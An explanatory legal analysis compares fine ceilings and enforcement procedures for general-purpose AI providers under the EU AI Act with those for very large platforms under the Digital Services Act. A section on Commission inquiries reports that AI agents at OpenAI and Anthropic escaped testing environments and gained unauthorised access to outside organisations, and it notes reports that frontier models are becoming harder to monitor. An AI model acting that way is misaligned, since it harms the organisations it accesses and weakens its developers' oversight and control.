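# Fine ceilings for general-purpose AI providers and very large online platforms in EU law

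## How the Commission comes to fine an AI developer or a platform

The European Union regulates AI developers and large online platforms under separate laws. The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act) of 2024 sets rules for companies that develop, sell or use AI in the EU. The Digital Services Act (DSA) of 2022 sets rules for online services that carry other people's content, such as social networks, marketplaces and search engines. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, enforces both laws against the largest companies they cover. The Commission can fine the developer of a general-purpose AI model up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover (sales revenue before costs) or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can fine a very large online platform up to 6 percent of its worldwide annual turnover.

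The Commission has had the power to fine AI developers only since 2 August 2026. By 6 December it had got as far as questioning OpenAI and Anthropic, the developers of ChatGPT and Claude, about incidents involving their AI agents, which is still several steps short of a fine.

### Whom the two laws cover

The AI Act covers many kinds of AI, but the 3 percent ceiling discussed here applies to general-purpose AI models. Under the legal definition, given in the law firm Steptoe's guide *EU AI Act Obligations for GPAI Models Now Applicable*, such a model shows significant generality, can perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into many other systems. The company that develops the model and places it on the EU market is its provider. That company's headquarters can be anywhere, as Stan (2026) points out in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

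Every provider must keep technical documentation, inform the companies that build on its model, have a policy for respecting copyright, and publish a summary of its training data. Providers of models with systemic risk, meaning the most capable ones, must also test those models, assess and reduce their risks, keep them secure, and report serious incidents. A breach can therefore consist of missing or inadequate paperwork. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported in August 2026 that many developers had so far supplied only sketchy summaries of their training data, or none.

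The DSA applies to online intermediaries of every size, but its heaviest duties fall on very large online platforms. These are platforms and search engines that have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, roughly a tenth of the population, and that the Commission has formally designated. Each year they must assess the risks their services create, such as illegal content or effects on elections and minors, and they must take steps to reduce those risks. They must also pay for independent audits, keep a public archive of the advertisements they show, and give researchers access to data.

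National authorities enforce most of the AI Act, but the Commission has exclusive jurisdiction over general-purpose models, as the law firm Orrick (2024) explained when the Act was close to adoption. The Commission exercises this power through its AI Office. The Act's preamble justifies the arrangement by the value of pooling expertise at EU level. It is also practical, because a small number of companies supply models to the whole EU and few national authorities could staff a team able to evaluate one. The AI Office also enforces the Act's transparency rules and prohibitions for some finished AI systems. 1848's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, a repost of a Commission press release, lists these as systems from the same provider as the underlying model and systems inside very large online platforms.

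Under the DSA, each EU country's regulator supervises the ordinary platforms based there, while the Commission supervises the very large ones and alone enforces the duties that apply only to them. Otherwise Ireland would have to do much of the supervision, because many of the big American platforms have their European headquarters there.

### Ceilings, fines and periodic penalty payments

The 3 and 6 percent figures are ceilings, the highest fines the law allows for an infringement. The Commission may go as far below them as the case warrants. For example, it could fine an AI developer with a global turnover of €10 billion at most €300 million. A fine of €30 million would be a tenth of that ceiling, or 0.3 percent of the company's turnover.

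When the Commission sets the amount of a fine under the AI Act, it considers the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement and what is proportionate. The European Commission's *Article 101*, the official text of the fining provision, also requires it to consider the provider's commitments, including those in a code of practice. This factor will come up often because most of the relevant providers have signed the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document on how to meet the duties.

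A fine punishes a past breach, and the company owes it even if it has since corrected the breach. A periodic penalty payment is meant to make a company obey a decision, such as an order to hand over documents. The Commission sets a sum for each day the company fails to obey, and the total stops increasing on the day it complies. A company that ignores an order under the DSA can face both.

### When the duties and the powers began

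Providers of general-purpose models have had to meet their duties since 2 August 2025, and the Commission's enforcement powers started on 2 August 2026. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the AI Office received information from providers during the intervening year and held "technical compliance dialogues" with them about assessing and reducing systemic risks. The Commission still prefers these dialogues and expects to use its formal powers where they prove insufficient. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, also describes the period as cooperative.

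Article 111 of the Act gives providers longer, until 2 August 2027, to make models placed on the market before 2 August 2025 comply. Particle.news' *EU AI Act Transparency Rules for ChatGPT and Gemini Take Effect* accordingly dates fines over existing models from August 2027. Developers replace their leading models several times a year, so the extension probably protects few models that still matter commercially.

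### An AI Act case, step by step

Under the AI Act, the Commission may fine a provider that intentionally or negligently infringes the Act's own duties, fails to answer an information request properly, fails to carry out a measure the Commission has requested, or fails to give access to a model for evaluation. A company with sound safety practices could therefore still be fined, up to the same ceiling, for how it responds to the investigation.

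*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* of 20 July 2026 sets out the detailed procedure. It entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026).

A case usually starts with a request from the Commission for the documentation that the AI Act requires the provider to keep, plus any further information needed to assess compliance. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 91 Power to Request Documentation and Information* reproduces the provision, which lets the AI Office hold a structured dialogue with the provider before the request is sent. It is somewhat unclear how soon a provider that does not respond can be fined. Article 101 allows a fine for failing to comply with a request, without further conditions. Euractiv instead describes a process in which the Commission sends a second request if the first goes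 unanswered, and only the second carries the risk of a fine.

If the answers are not enough, the AI Office may evaluate the model itself, after consulting the AI Board, which brings together the member states. It may also do so to investigate systemic risks at EU level, in particular after an alert from the Scientific Panel, a body of independent experts; ai-act-law.eu sets out both grounds. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes the AI Office's powers as a sequence designed to escalate, and the evaluation is a large step up from a letter. Under the implementing regulation, the Commission can demand:

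- access through the programming interface that customers use, or internal access up to the level that the provider's own employees have;
- the source code and the model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that determine the model's behaviour;
- access to the infrastructure that hosts the model, and the ability to inspect and change the system's state while interacting with it.

The Commission can also require the provider to switch off logging that would reveal what the evaluators did. Otherwise, the provider could use the logs to work out what the Commission suspected.

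The Commission may appoint outside experts to carry out the evaluation. It checks their independence by looking at shared ownership, staff and funding, and at contracts with any provider over at least the previous 12 months. The provider may object to an expert, giving reasons. Experts who pass this test may be hard to find, because people who know frontier models well have often worked with the companies that make them.

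The Commission can also request measures from the provider, such as steps to reduce a risk, and can have a model restricted or withdrawn from the market.

All of this can happen before the Commission opens formal proceedings. By opening them, the Commission signals only that it is considering a fine. The regulation does not require it to have found an infringement at that point. Complaints from companies that build on a model can also lead to proceedings.

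In urgent cases, the Commission may order interim measures before opening proceedings if there is a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. These measures can include keeping a model off the market. The Commission needs only a prima facie finding of infringement, meaning that the evidence points to a breach at first sight.

Once the Commission has built a case, it sends the provider its preliminary findings, a written statement of what it believes the company did wrong. The provider then has at least 21 days to reply in no more than 50 pages, not counting annexes that serve purely as evidence. The Commission may extend the deadline if the provider gives reasons for its request, and it may ignore anything that arrives late. Three weeks is short for a dispute over how a company tests its models, so large developers will probably ask for more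 time routinely.

The provider can see the Commission's file only after the Commission issues its preliminary findings. It then receives every document the findings mention, with business secrets blacked out. A limited number of outside lawyers, economists and technical experts, whose names the Commission has in advance, receive the unredacted file but may not show its contents to the company that hired them. Neither the provider nor these outside advisers can see the Commission's internal documents. The main reason for this awkward arrangement is that the file may well contain rivals' confidential papers.

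The Commission then adopts a decision that either imposes a fine or closes the case. It may reopen a closed case if the company gave it incomplete or misleading information, if the company breaks binding commitments, or if the model's systemic risks change significantly. The regulation sets no deadline for finishing an open case.

The Commission has a limitation period of five years to impose a fine, counted from the conduct or, if the conduct continued, from the day it stopped. Each formal step, even an information request or an invitation to a dialogue, restarts the five years, up to an outer limit of ten. For conduct that ended in July 2026, the last possible date would be July 2036, plus any time the case spent before the Court of Justice. Once a fine is final, the Commission has another five years to collect it, and similar rules govern when that period restarts.

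A company can challenge a fine in the EU courts, starting with the General Court. Besides checking for legal errors, the judges have unlimited jurisdiction over the amount and may cancel, reduce or increase the fine, so an appeal carries some risk for the company.

### The same steps under the DSA

The DSA's procedure is older and has much the same structure. The main difference is that DSA investigators examine how a company runs its service, using tools suited to that purpose.

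| Step | AI Act, model providers | DSA, very large online platforms |
|---|---|---|
| First questions | Information request, often after a dialogue | Information request |
| Investigation | Evaluation of the model, if need be down to its weights | Interviews, inspections of premises, access to data and algorithms |
| Urgent orders | Interim measures before proceedings open | Interim measures in the course of proceedings |
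| Time to answer preliminary findings | At least 21 days | At least 14 days |
| Outcome | Fine, or closure | Decision finding non-compliance, usually with a fine possible; or binding commitments; or closure |
| Limitation period for a fine | Five years, restarting, ten at most | Five years, restarting, ten at most |
| Court review | Court may cancel, reduce or increase the fine | Court may cancel, reduce or increase the fine |

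A DSA case can end without a fine if the platform commits to changes that the Commission accepts and makes binding. The AI Act also lets the Commission make a provider's commitments binding, and breaking them is one of the grounds for reopening a closed case.

### The inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

In the summer of 2026, AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic got out of testing environments and gained unauthorised access to outside organisations. OpenAI's agents accessed Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and Anthropic's accessed three organisations.

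The Commission sent its first formal information requests to model providers on 24 August, according to Mätzler. Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions. Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, told Euractiv that week that the Commission wanted to know how developers protect their models from theft, how much access they give outside evaluators and how they monitor use after release. Separately, the Commission asked more than 30 companies about copyright. Virkkunen did not name any recipients at the time, but inside-it.ch's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026) reports that by 12 October she had named OpenAI and Anthropic and said that several Chinese firms had also received binding requests.

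It is unclear whether the two companies were among the August recipients. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) dates the requests about the incidents to October. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Euronews report that both companies had by then handed over documents voluntarily, but that the AI Office found these insufficient. The Commission had also convened a special meeting of the Scientific Panel on 9 October to discuss loss of control over models (European Commission, *AI scientific panel*).

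In November the Commission asked further questions about how many incidents there had been, where they affected the EU, and how each company had changed its risk assessment, security and safety practices in response (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. That month, three civil society groups, joined by two members of the European Parliament and several researchers, urged EU leaders to follow the requests with the full range of powers, up to fines and removal from the market. Their letter noted that the most demanding duties rest on what providers declare about themselves, which is also true of the inquiry while it consists of questions and answers.

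On 4 December Bloomberg reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies. Proceedings could open in December or be delayed until January 2027. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing both companies' replies. Stanciuc's account of 6 December mentions no further step.

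OpenAI disclosed its incident in July 2026, after the duties began but before the Commission gained the power to fine on 2 August. The implementing regulation has no rule for conduct in that interval. The Commission would have a stronger case for fining failings that continued past 2 August, or a misleading answer to one of its requests.

### Does the research exemption cover the incidents?

The larger legal obstacle is Article 2 of the AI Act, which exempts research, testing and development of a model until the provider places the model on the market. Both incidents happened during tests, so lawyers who doubt the Commission's case argue that the Act does not apply, though the companies may have broken other laws, such as those on computer crime. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) presented it as an open question whether the Act covers models that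 escape a testing environment.

Bloomberg's unnamed sources took the opposite view, saying the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The Act gives this reading some support. Article 55 obliges providers of models with systemic risk to assess and mitigate risks that may stem from a model's development, as well as from its sale or use. Providers must also notify the Commission once they know they are developing one of the most advanced models. These duties would make little sense if the Act covered nothing that happened before release.

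Article 2 also does not extend the exemption to "testing in real world conditions", which the Act defines as a trial of an AI system for its intended purpose outside the laboratory. An agent that leaves a test environment by accident does not fit that definition well, so this exclusion is probably of limited help to the Commission in such a case.

Much may depend on whether the models involved were already on sale, which is unclear from the published accounts. The general exemption in Article 2 ends when a model reaches the market, so a company testing a model that customers could already use would have a much weaker claim to it. If the model was still unreleased, the Commission would have to rely on the reference to development in Article 55 and persuade the Court of Justice that it prevails over the exemption.

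## The 3 percent and 6 percent ceilings, clause by clause

If either inquiry ends in a fine, Article 101 of the AI Act will cap it. Article 74 of the DSA sets the caps for very large online platforms. For a large company that breaks the substantive rules, the DSA's ceiling is twice as high as the AI Act's. For one that misleads or obstructs investigators, the DSA's ceiling is only 1 percent, while the AI Act's is still 3 percent.

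The table compares Article 101 of the AI Act with Article 74 of the DSA. The AI Act text is the European Commission's consolidated version of 27 July 2026, and the DSA text is the final version that the Council of the European Union published in 2022. The rows on commitments, codes and court review draw on neighbouring articles.

| | AI Act, Article 101 | DSA, Article 74 |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage of worldwide annual turnover | 3 percent for all finable conduct | 6 percent for breaches of substance, 1 percent for failures during an investigation |
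| Fixed amount | €15 million, where that is more than 3 percent | None |
| Finable conduct | Infringing the Act; ignoring an information request or answering it wrongly; not carrying out a requested measure; not giving access to a model | At 6 percent: infringing the DSA, disobeying interim measures, breaking binding commitments. At 1 percent: wrong or missing information, refusing an inspection, disobeying monitoring measures, misusing access to the file |
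| Fault required | Intention or negligence | Intention or negligence |
| Factors that set the amount | Nature, gravity and duration; proportionality and appropriateness | Nature, gravity, duration and recurrence; for the 1 percent fines, also the delay caused |
| Commitments to the Commission | Can end a case; the Commission must also consider them when it sets a fine | Can end a case; not listed as a factor in the amount |
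| Codes | The Commission must consider commitments made in codes of practice | Not listed as a factor in the amount; can form part of a plan to correct the breach |
| Relief for small firms | None | None |
| Court review | The Court of Justice may cancel, reduce or increase the fine | The same, under Article 81 |

### Breaking the rules themselves

Both articles allow a fine for infringing "the relevant provisions" of the law, and neither ranks those provisions by importance. A developer that never publishes a summary of its training data faces the same 3 percent ceiling as one that fails to assess whether its model could help someone attack a power grid. The DSA's 6 percent ceiling likewise applies whichever of the relevant provisions is infringed. The seriousness of the breach affects only how far below the ceiling the Commission sets the fine.

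The DSA also applies the 6 percent ceiling to ignoring interim measures and breaking commitments that the Commission has made binding. Article 101 lists neither, but it does cover failure to carry out a measure that the Commission has requested under Article 93. Such a measure can go as far as withdrawing a model from the market.

The consequences for an AI provider that breaks a binding commitment are less clear. The Commission could argue that the provider has disobeyed a measure under Article 93, since that article also governs commitments. But Article 101 refers to a measure "requested" under Article 93, whereas the provider offers a commitment. The Commission would probably be safer reopening the case and fining the original infringement.

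The laws also differ in what accompanies a fine. Under the DSA, the Commission imposes a fine for a substantive breach in a non-compliance decision, in which it must order the platform to take the steps needed to comply within a set period. A platform that has breached one of the duties specific to very large platforms must also draw up an action plan that includes an independent audit. The board of national regulators has a month to give its opinion on the plan, and the Commission then has a month to decide whether it is good enough.

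Article 101 provides only for the fine. The Commission would have to request any corrective measures separately, so an AI developer could in principle pay a fine without the Commission ordering it to change anything. I would be surprised if that happened during a serious continuing breach, but it is conceivable if the company has already fixed the problem.

### Misleading or obstructing the Commission

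*DSA decoded #1* (2024), a guide by the law firm Freshfields, puts DSA fines at 1 to 6 percent, depending on the type of infringement. The 1 percent ceiling covers a platform's failures during an investigation, such as giving incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, refusing an inspection, or disobeying an order to explain its algorithms or keep documents. The Commission can also impose these fines on other people and companies it questions, whereas Article 101 of the AI Act allows fines only on the provider.

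Under Article 101, a misleading answer and a refusal to give access to a model have the same 3 percent ceiling as a breach of the Act's main duties. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the ceilings work out as follows:

- for a breach of substance, €300 million under the AI Act and €600 million under the DSA;
- for a misleading answer, €300 million under the AI Act and €100 million under the DSA.

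The DSA is also more lenient about unanswered requests for information. A platform can be fined for ignoring a request that the Commission makes by formal decision, but not for ignoring a simple request, though any answer it gives must be correct. Article 101 does not make this distinction, although Euractiv's account of a second, riskier request suggests that the Commission may do something similar in practice.

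Because of the DSA's gap between 6 and 1 percent, a platform that expects its documents to prove a serious breach could decide that a fine for withholding them is cheaper. The Commission can add daily penalty payments until the platform hands the documents over, which makes that strategy much less attractive. These payments are less effective against a false answer that nobody detects. The ceilings give an AI developer no comparable reason to prefer obstruction.

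The inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic consist so far of questions and answers. If a company misled the Commission about the incidents, the Commission could fine it without first deciding whether the research exemption covers them, provided the request for information was lawful. The company could still contest the lawfulness of the request.

Article 101 lists all four kinds of conduct in one sentence under one maximum, so it is unclear whether a provider that breached a duty and lied about it would face one 3 percent ceiling or two. The DSA puts its two ceilings in separate paragraphs with separate decisions, which makes it easier to impose one fine for the breach and another for the lie.

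### Negligence and the factors that set the amount

Neither article defines negligence. In ordinary terms, a company is negligent if it breaks the rules unintentionally but could have avoided this by taking reasonable care. Negligence is usually not hard to show when a large company with a legal department misses a filing or leaves out a required document.

Negligence could be harder to show for the risks of frontier models. A developer might run the tests that experts recommended at the time and still miss a dangerous ability. The Commission would then have to show what a careful developer would have done differently, in a field where good practice changes within months. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice will probably serve as a reference point, because it describes in some detail what its signatories agreed to do.

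Once it has established fault, the Commission weighs largely the same factors to set the fine under either law. The DSA adds recurrence, so a platform that has broken the rules before can expect a higher fine. Article 101 does not mention recurrence, though the Commission could presumably treat a repeated breach as more serious. Unlike Article 74, Article 101 requires fines to be "effective, proportionate and dissuasive", a standard formula in EU law.

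The AI Act is much more detailed about fines that national authorities impose under Article 99, which mostly concern finished AI systems. In the text that the Council of the European Union published in 2024, that article lists ten groups of factors, including the company's size and market share, the money it gained or saved through the infringement, whether it reported the problem itself, and whether another authority has already fined it for the same conduct. The list also includes intention and negligence, so on the face of the text they affect the amount of a national fine. Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a model provider only for intentional or negligent conduct.

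Some of these factors might have helped model providers. Article 99 gives a developer that promptly reports its own incident an express argument for a lower fine, whereas under Article 101 the developer would have to base that argument on gravity or proportionality. The omission of financial gain helps providers instead, since a company that saved a lot of money by skipping safety work may not have those savings explicitly counted against it. The Commission can probably still consider both self-reporting and financial gain, because Article 101 does not present its list of factors as complete.

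### Commitments and codes of practice

Peers (2026) describes the binding commitments that can end a DSA case as, in effect, a settlement. Freshfields gives the example of TikTok's binding commitment to withdraw its TikTok Lite Rewards programme. If TikTok broke that commitment, the Commission could fine it up to 6 percent of its turnover without first proving that the programme was unlawful.

The AI Act's version is narrower, because Article 93 lets the Commission make commitments binding only when the provider of a model with systemic risk offers measures to reduce a systemic risk at EU level. A developer accused of an inadequate copyright policy could not settle this way. It could still offer to improve the policy, and the Commission could take that into account informally.

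Under Article 101, commitments are also a factor in the amount of a fine, whether they are binding or made in a code of practice. Signatories of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice will presumably cite this clause to argue for a lower fine.

However, the clause does not require commitments to lower the fine. If a developer promised in the code to test its models in a certain way and then did not, the Commission could treat the broken promise as evidence that the company knew what it should have done. A signatory that kept its promises but infringed the Act on some detail would have a much better case for leniency. A company that never signed has no such commitments for the Commission to weigh for or against it.

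After the Commission finds a breach of the DSA, the platform may include participation in a code of conduct in its action plan. The Commission must consider this when it decides whether the plan is sufficient, but Article 74 does not list codes among the factors for setting the fine.

### What the €15 million alternative does

€15 million equals 3 percent of turnover when turnover is €500 million. Above that point, 3 percent of turnover is the ceiling. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the ceiling is €300 million, twenty times the fixed amount.

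The ceiling stays at €15 million for any company with a turnover below €500 million, so it is a larger share of turnover for smaller companies. It is 15 percent for a developer with a turnover of €100 million and 75 percent for one with €20 million. A developer with a turnover of less than €15 million could in theory receive a fine larger than its annual turnover. The Commission may, however, impose a much smaller fine on a company of any size.

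The fixed amount also changes the comparison with the DSA. Six percent of turnover equals €15 million when turnover is €250 million, so for companies with lower turnover, the AI Act has the higher ceiling even for substantive breaches. Between €250 million and €500 million, the DSA's ceiling is higher but less than double the AI Act's. From €500 million upwards, it is exactly double.

There is a sensible case for a fixed amount in a law about AI models. A new laboratory may release a powerful model before it has much revenue, or give the model away, and a fine capped at 3 percent of its turnover would then be too small to deter it. Article 74 applies only to very large online platforms. Most of them earn a lot, so a percentage alone usually sets a high ceiling, but a platform that earned little would face a very low one.

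### The AI Act's own scale of 7, 3 and 1 percent

Article 99 has three levels of fine, each with a fixed amount as the alternative:

- 7 percent or €35 million for prohibited practices;
- 3 percent or €15 million for breaching most other duties, including those on high-risk AI systems and on transparency;
- 1 percent or €7.5 million for giving authorities incorrect, incomplete or misleading information.

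Some guides, including one by the certification company AI CERTs, give 1.5 percent for the lowest level, but the adopted law sets 1 percent. The percentage determines the ceiling once turnover exceeds €500 million at the two higher levels and €750 million at the lowest.

Model providers thus share the middle level with the makers and users of high-risk AI systems, such as software that sorts job applications. This includes providers of the most capable models, although the Act imposes extra duties on them because of the scale of harm their models could cause. A company that fails to control a systemic risk has the same percentage ceiling as an employer that misuses a recruitment tool. The company's ceiling in euros will usually be much higher, since large developers have far higher turnovers than most employers.

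Article 101 is stricter on information failures than the rest of the AI Act and the DSA. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, 2026) made this difference more noticeable by giving the AI Office responsibility for many AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying model. A new Article 75c applies the Article 99 scale to those systems. A developer that gives the AI Office a misleading answer therefore faces a ceiling of 1 percent if the request was about its chatbot, but 3 percent if it was about the model inside the chatbot.

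The same amendment exposes developers that sell both models and products to a ceiling above 3 percent at EU level. If a company's finished system falls under one of the AI Act's prohibitions, the AI Office can fine it up to 7 percent of turnover, which is more than the DSA allows for any infringement. The amendment also extends these prohibitions, from 2 December 2026, to certain systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent.

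### No relief for small model developers

Article 99 caps fines for small and medium-sized companies at the percentage or the fixed amount, whichever is *lower*, reversing the usual rule. In July 2026 the European Parliament and the Council of the European Union extended this relief to small mid-caps, companies that are too large to count as medium-sized but are still fairly small. ACT's *What European startups and SMEs should know* (2026), a guide from a technology trade association, puts the limits at 750 employees and €150 million in turnover. Small mid-caps receive the relief at the 3 and 1 percent levels but not for prohibited practices.

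Article 101 contains no such rule. The relief in Article 99 applies to fines "referred to in this Article", so it does not carry over to model providers, and the 2026 amendment did not touch Article 101. Every company that qualifies for the relief is far below the €500 million mark, where the difference is greatest:

- A company with a turnover of €20 million has a ceiling of €600,000 for breaching the rules on high-risk systems and €15 million for breaching the rules on models.
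- A mid-cap with a turnover of €150 million has ceilings of €4.5 million and €15 million respectively.

A start-up that sells a chatbot built on its own model could face both ceilings from the same office. Article 75c applies the whole Article 99 scale, including the relief, so the relief covers fines for the chatbot but not for the model.

The 2024 compromise put the relief for smaller companies in the general article on penalties but not in the article on model providers, and nobody added it later. Lawmakers reopened the penalties chapter in 2026 specifically to help smaller companies, which makes the omission harder to explain as an oversight. One possible justification is that a dangerous model is just as dangerous when a small company makes it. That would explain a strict ceiling for models with systemic risk better than it explains the same ceiling for a small developer with incomplete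 paperwork.

A small developer would have to rely on proportionality, which Article 101 requires the Commission to respect and which the Court of Justice can enforce by reducing the fine. A fine anywhere near 75 percent of annual turnover would be very hard to defend for an ordinary first breach. Still, a written ceiling of €600,000 would give a company and its investors more certainty than an argument about proportionality.

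### How model providers came to have a 3 percent ceiling

The Commission's original proposal of April 2021 had no separate rules for general-purpose models. It would have set fines of up to 6 percent or €30 million for prohibited practices and for poor data governance in high-risk systems, 4 percent or €20 million for most other breaches, and 2 percent or €10 million for misleading the authorities. The 6 percent ceiling was the same as the DSA's, but it did not concern model providers.

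The European Parliament's position, adopted on 14 June 2023, added duties for what it called foundation models. Parliament raised the ceiling for prohibited practices to 7 percent or €40 million, but proposed only 2 percent or €10 million for breaches by providers of foundation models. The final ceiling of 3 percent is higher than Parliament proposed.

Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, reached a political agreement in talks from 6 to 8 December 2023. The Council's Presidency explained the outcome to the member states' ambassadors in *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (Council of the European Union, 2024), a note dated 26 January 2024. The Presidency wrote that the maximum fine for model providers had been "aligned to those for providers of high-risk AI systems". Negotiators had set the maximum for prohibited practices at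 7 percent, slightly above the 6.5 percent in the Council's mandate, and the other levels slightly below the Council's position.

The model providers' ceiling thus followed from a bargain over high-risk systems. Negotiators made one special concession to model providers, an additional one-year grace period during which the Commission could not fine them. The Presidency highlighted this period, and its stated purpose in the draft article was to allow providers "sufficient time to adapt".

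The wording changed little after that. The draft's sentence on commitments was missing a verb (the Commission "shall also into account" them), and the consolidated text of July 2026 still has the mistake. The ambassadors endorsed the compromise on 2 February 2024. According to European Sources Online, an information service on EU affairs, Parliament approved it on 13 March and the Council on 21 May, and the Act was published on 12 July.

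The documented explanation for the AI Act's 3 percent ceiling is alignment with high-risk systems. Neither the Presidency's note nor the Act's recitals explain why the ceiling is half the DSA's. The ratio may well be a coincidence, since the note's passage on penalties does not mention the DSA and the recital on fines for model providers refers only to "appropriate levels".

Any explanation that goes further is interpretation. Lawmakers set the ceiling for prohibited AI practices above the DSA's, which makes it less likely that they chose the lower figure because they considered AI models less dangerous than large platforms. It seems more plausible that they wanted a consistent scale within the AI Act and had little reason to compare each level with another law. Article 74 also applies only to companies that the Commission has designated for their size, while Article 101 covers every provider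 of a general-purpose model, including small ones.

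## Daily penalty payments and the gap in the rules for AI models

Besides fines, the DSA allows the Commission to impose periodic penalty payments on a very large online platform, with no limit on the number of days they can run. The AI Act gives the Commission the same power over some finished AI systems, but apparently not over general-purpose AI models. A developer that refuses to hand over documents about its model therefore risks a fine, but not a daily penalty for continuing to refuse.

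### How daily payments work under the DSA

Under Article 76 of the DSA, which Prighter's *Periodic penalty payments* reproduces, the Commission can use periodic penalty payments to make a company do any of the following:

- supply correct and complete information that the Commission has demanded by formal decision;
- submit to an inspection that the Commission has ordered;
- comply with interim measures;
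- keep commitments that the Commission has made binding;
- comply with a decision finding a breach of the DSA, including any action plan it requires.

The Commission can impose daily penalty payments under the DSA only to enforce an earlier decision. If a platform breaks the DSA, the Commission must first establish the breach and order the platform to end it, and can charge it by the day only if it fails to do so. The Commission can also impose the payments on other people and companies it questions, such as a platform's auditors.

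The decision sets the date from which the payments run, so the Commission can give the company a last chance to comply before it owes anything. Once the company has complied, the Commission may set the final sum below the amount that has built up, so even a company that is months late may still save money by complying. Unlike fines under Article 74, payments under Article 76 do not require intention or negligence.

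The maximum for each day is 5 percent of the company's average daily turnover. The legal text is clumsily worded, setting the limit at 5 percent of the "average daily income or worldwide annual turnover". Lawmakers can hardly have meant the second half literally, because it would allow a penalty of 5 percent of a whole year's turnover every day, and a company could owe its entire annual turnover after 20 days.

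The Digital Markets Act (DMA), a 2022 law that restricts how the largest platforms treat rivals and business users, contains a matching power. Stanciuc (2026), in *Google fined €890M in its first Digital Markets Act penalty*, describes the payments as 5 percent of average daily worldwide turnover. The European Commission's (2026) press release on the case warned of payments of up to 5 percent of Google's "total worldwide turnover". Daily payments at the maximum rate would reach that total only if Google failed to comply for a full year.

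### What the daily maximum adds up to

If T is a company's annual turnover, its average daily turnover is T/365. The most it can owe for one day is 0.05 × T/365, or T/7,300, which is about 0.014 percent of T. For n days the maximum is n × T/7,300.

| Days of disobedience | Maximum as a share of T | For a turnover of €10 billion | Equal to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.014 percent | €1.4 million | |
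| 30 | 0.41 percent | €41 million | |
| 73 | 1 percent | €100 million | DSA ceiling for failures during an investigation |
| 219 | 3 percent | €300 million | AI Act ceiling for model providers |
| 365 | 5 percent | €500 million | |
| 438 | 6 percent | €600 million | DSA ceiling for breaches of substance |

Daily payments are small at first compared with the fines the Commission could impose, but they have the advantage of growing over time. A platform that withholds documents can be fined at most 1 percent of turnover, but daily payments at the maximum rate would add another 1 percent after 73 days.

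At the maximum rate, the payments work like a 5 percent charge on the company's worldwide sales for as long as it disobeys. Even without a fine, the company would profit from disobeying only if it earned more than that from whatever it refuses to change.

### The missing power in Article 101

Article 101 of the AI Act allows the Commission to impose fines on model providers. In the European Commission's consolidated text, the words "periodic penalty payment" occur once, in the sentence on what the Commission must consider when it fixes the amount. The article does not give the Commission power to impose such a payment, and it sets no daily rate, start date or list of orders that the payments could enforce. The paragraph on court review mentions only fines.

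The implementing regulation of July 2026 adds to the confusion over periodic penalty payments. Under its Article 10, the Commission's investigative steps interrupt the limitation period for imposing "fines or periodic penalty payments", and Article 11 refers to the collection of both. Yet the recitals describe Article 101 of the AI Act as a power to fine, and the basic five-year limit in Article 10 covers only decisions to fine a provider.

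The implementing regulation could not have created a power to impose daily penalty payments, because Article 101 authorises the Commission to lay down procedures for decisions under the article's first paragraph, which concerns fines. The law firm CMS likewise described the proceedings under the draft regulation as ones that may result in fines.

Drafters most likely copied the phrase from other laws. Articles 10 and 11 closely follow the DSA's articles on limitation periods, where the reference to periodic penalty payments makes sense because Article 76 of the DSA provides for them. The phrase in Article 101 may also have been copied, or it may be left over from a stage of the negotiations when someone intended to include the power. It comes directly before the sentence with the missing verb, so it would not be the only drafting error in that paragraph.

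There is also a case that the Commission can impose periodic penalty payments on model providers. The recital that explains Article 101, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 169*, calls for the duties on these providers to be enforceable "inter alia, by means of fines", which implies that the Commission has other means. The Commission could also argue that courts prefer to give every phrase in a law some effect, and that the reference to periodic penalty payments has none unless the Commission can impose them.

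This argument is weak, however. The Commission has other means of enforcement, such as withdrawing a model from the market. A recital can help interpret a power but cannot create one. EU law also requires penalties to have a clear legal basis, and it would be hard to find one in a passing reference that does not specify the daily maximum.

The amendment of July 2026 makes it even harder to argue that the Commission can impose daily payments on model providers. Lawmakers gave the AI Office the power to impose such payments for certain AI systems, in a full paragraph that sets a rate and lists the orders covered. They amended Article 99 at the same time but left Article 101 unchanged. If the Commission tried to impose daily payments on a model provider, the provider would have a good chance of winning in court.

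### Daily payments for the chatbot but not for the model

The Digital Omnibus on AI, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), added the new power to the AI Act as Article 75c. The power covers the same products as the AI Office's power to fine. The maximum for each day is 5 percent of average daily turnover, in the same clumsy wording as the DSA's.

The AI Office can use these payments to make a company:

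- submit to an investigation or an inspection, and answer questions correctly during the inspection;
- comply with a formal decision demanding information;
- take corrective action, which can include withdrawing a product;
- keep binding commitments;
- comply with a decision finding a breach.

This is roughly what Article 76 of the DSA covers. Article 75c does not mention lowering the final sum once the company has complied, though the AI Office could presumably start with a moderate rate. The Court of Justice can change the amount, as it can with fines, and the money goes to the EU budget. If the company has broken the rules, the AI Office can also recover from it the full cost of supervision and enforcement.

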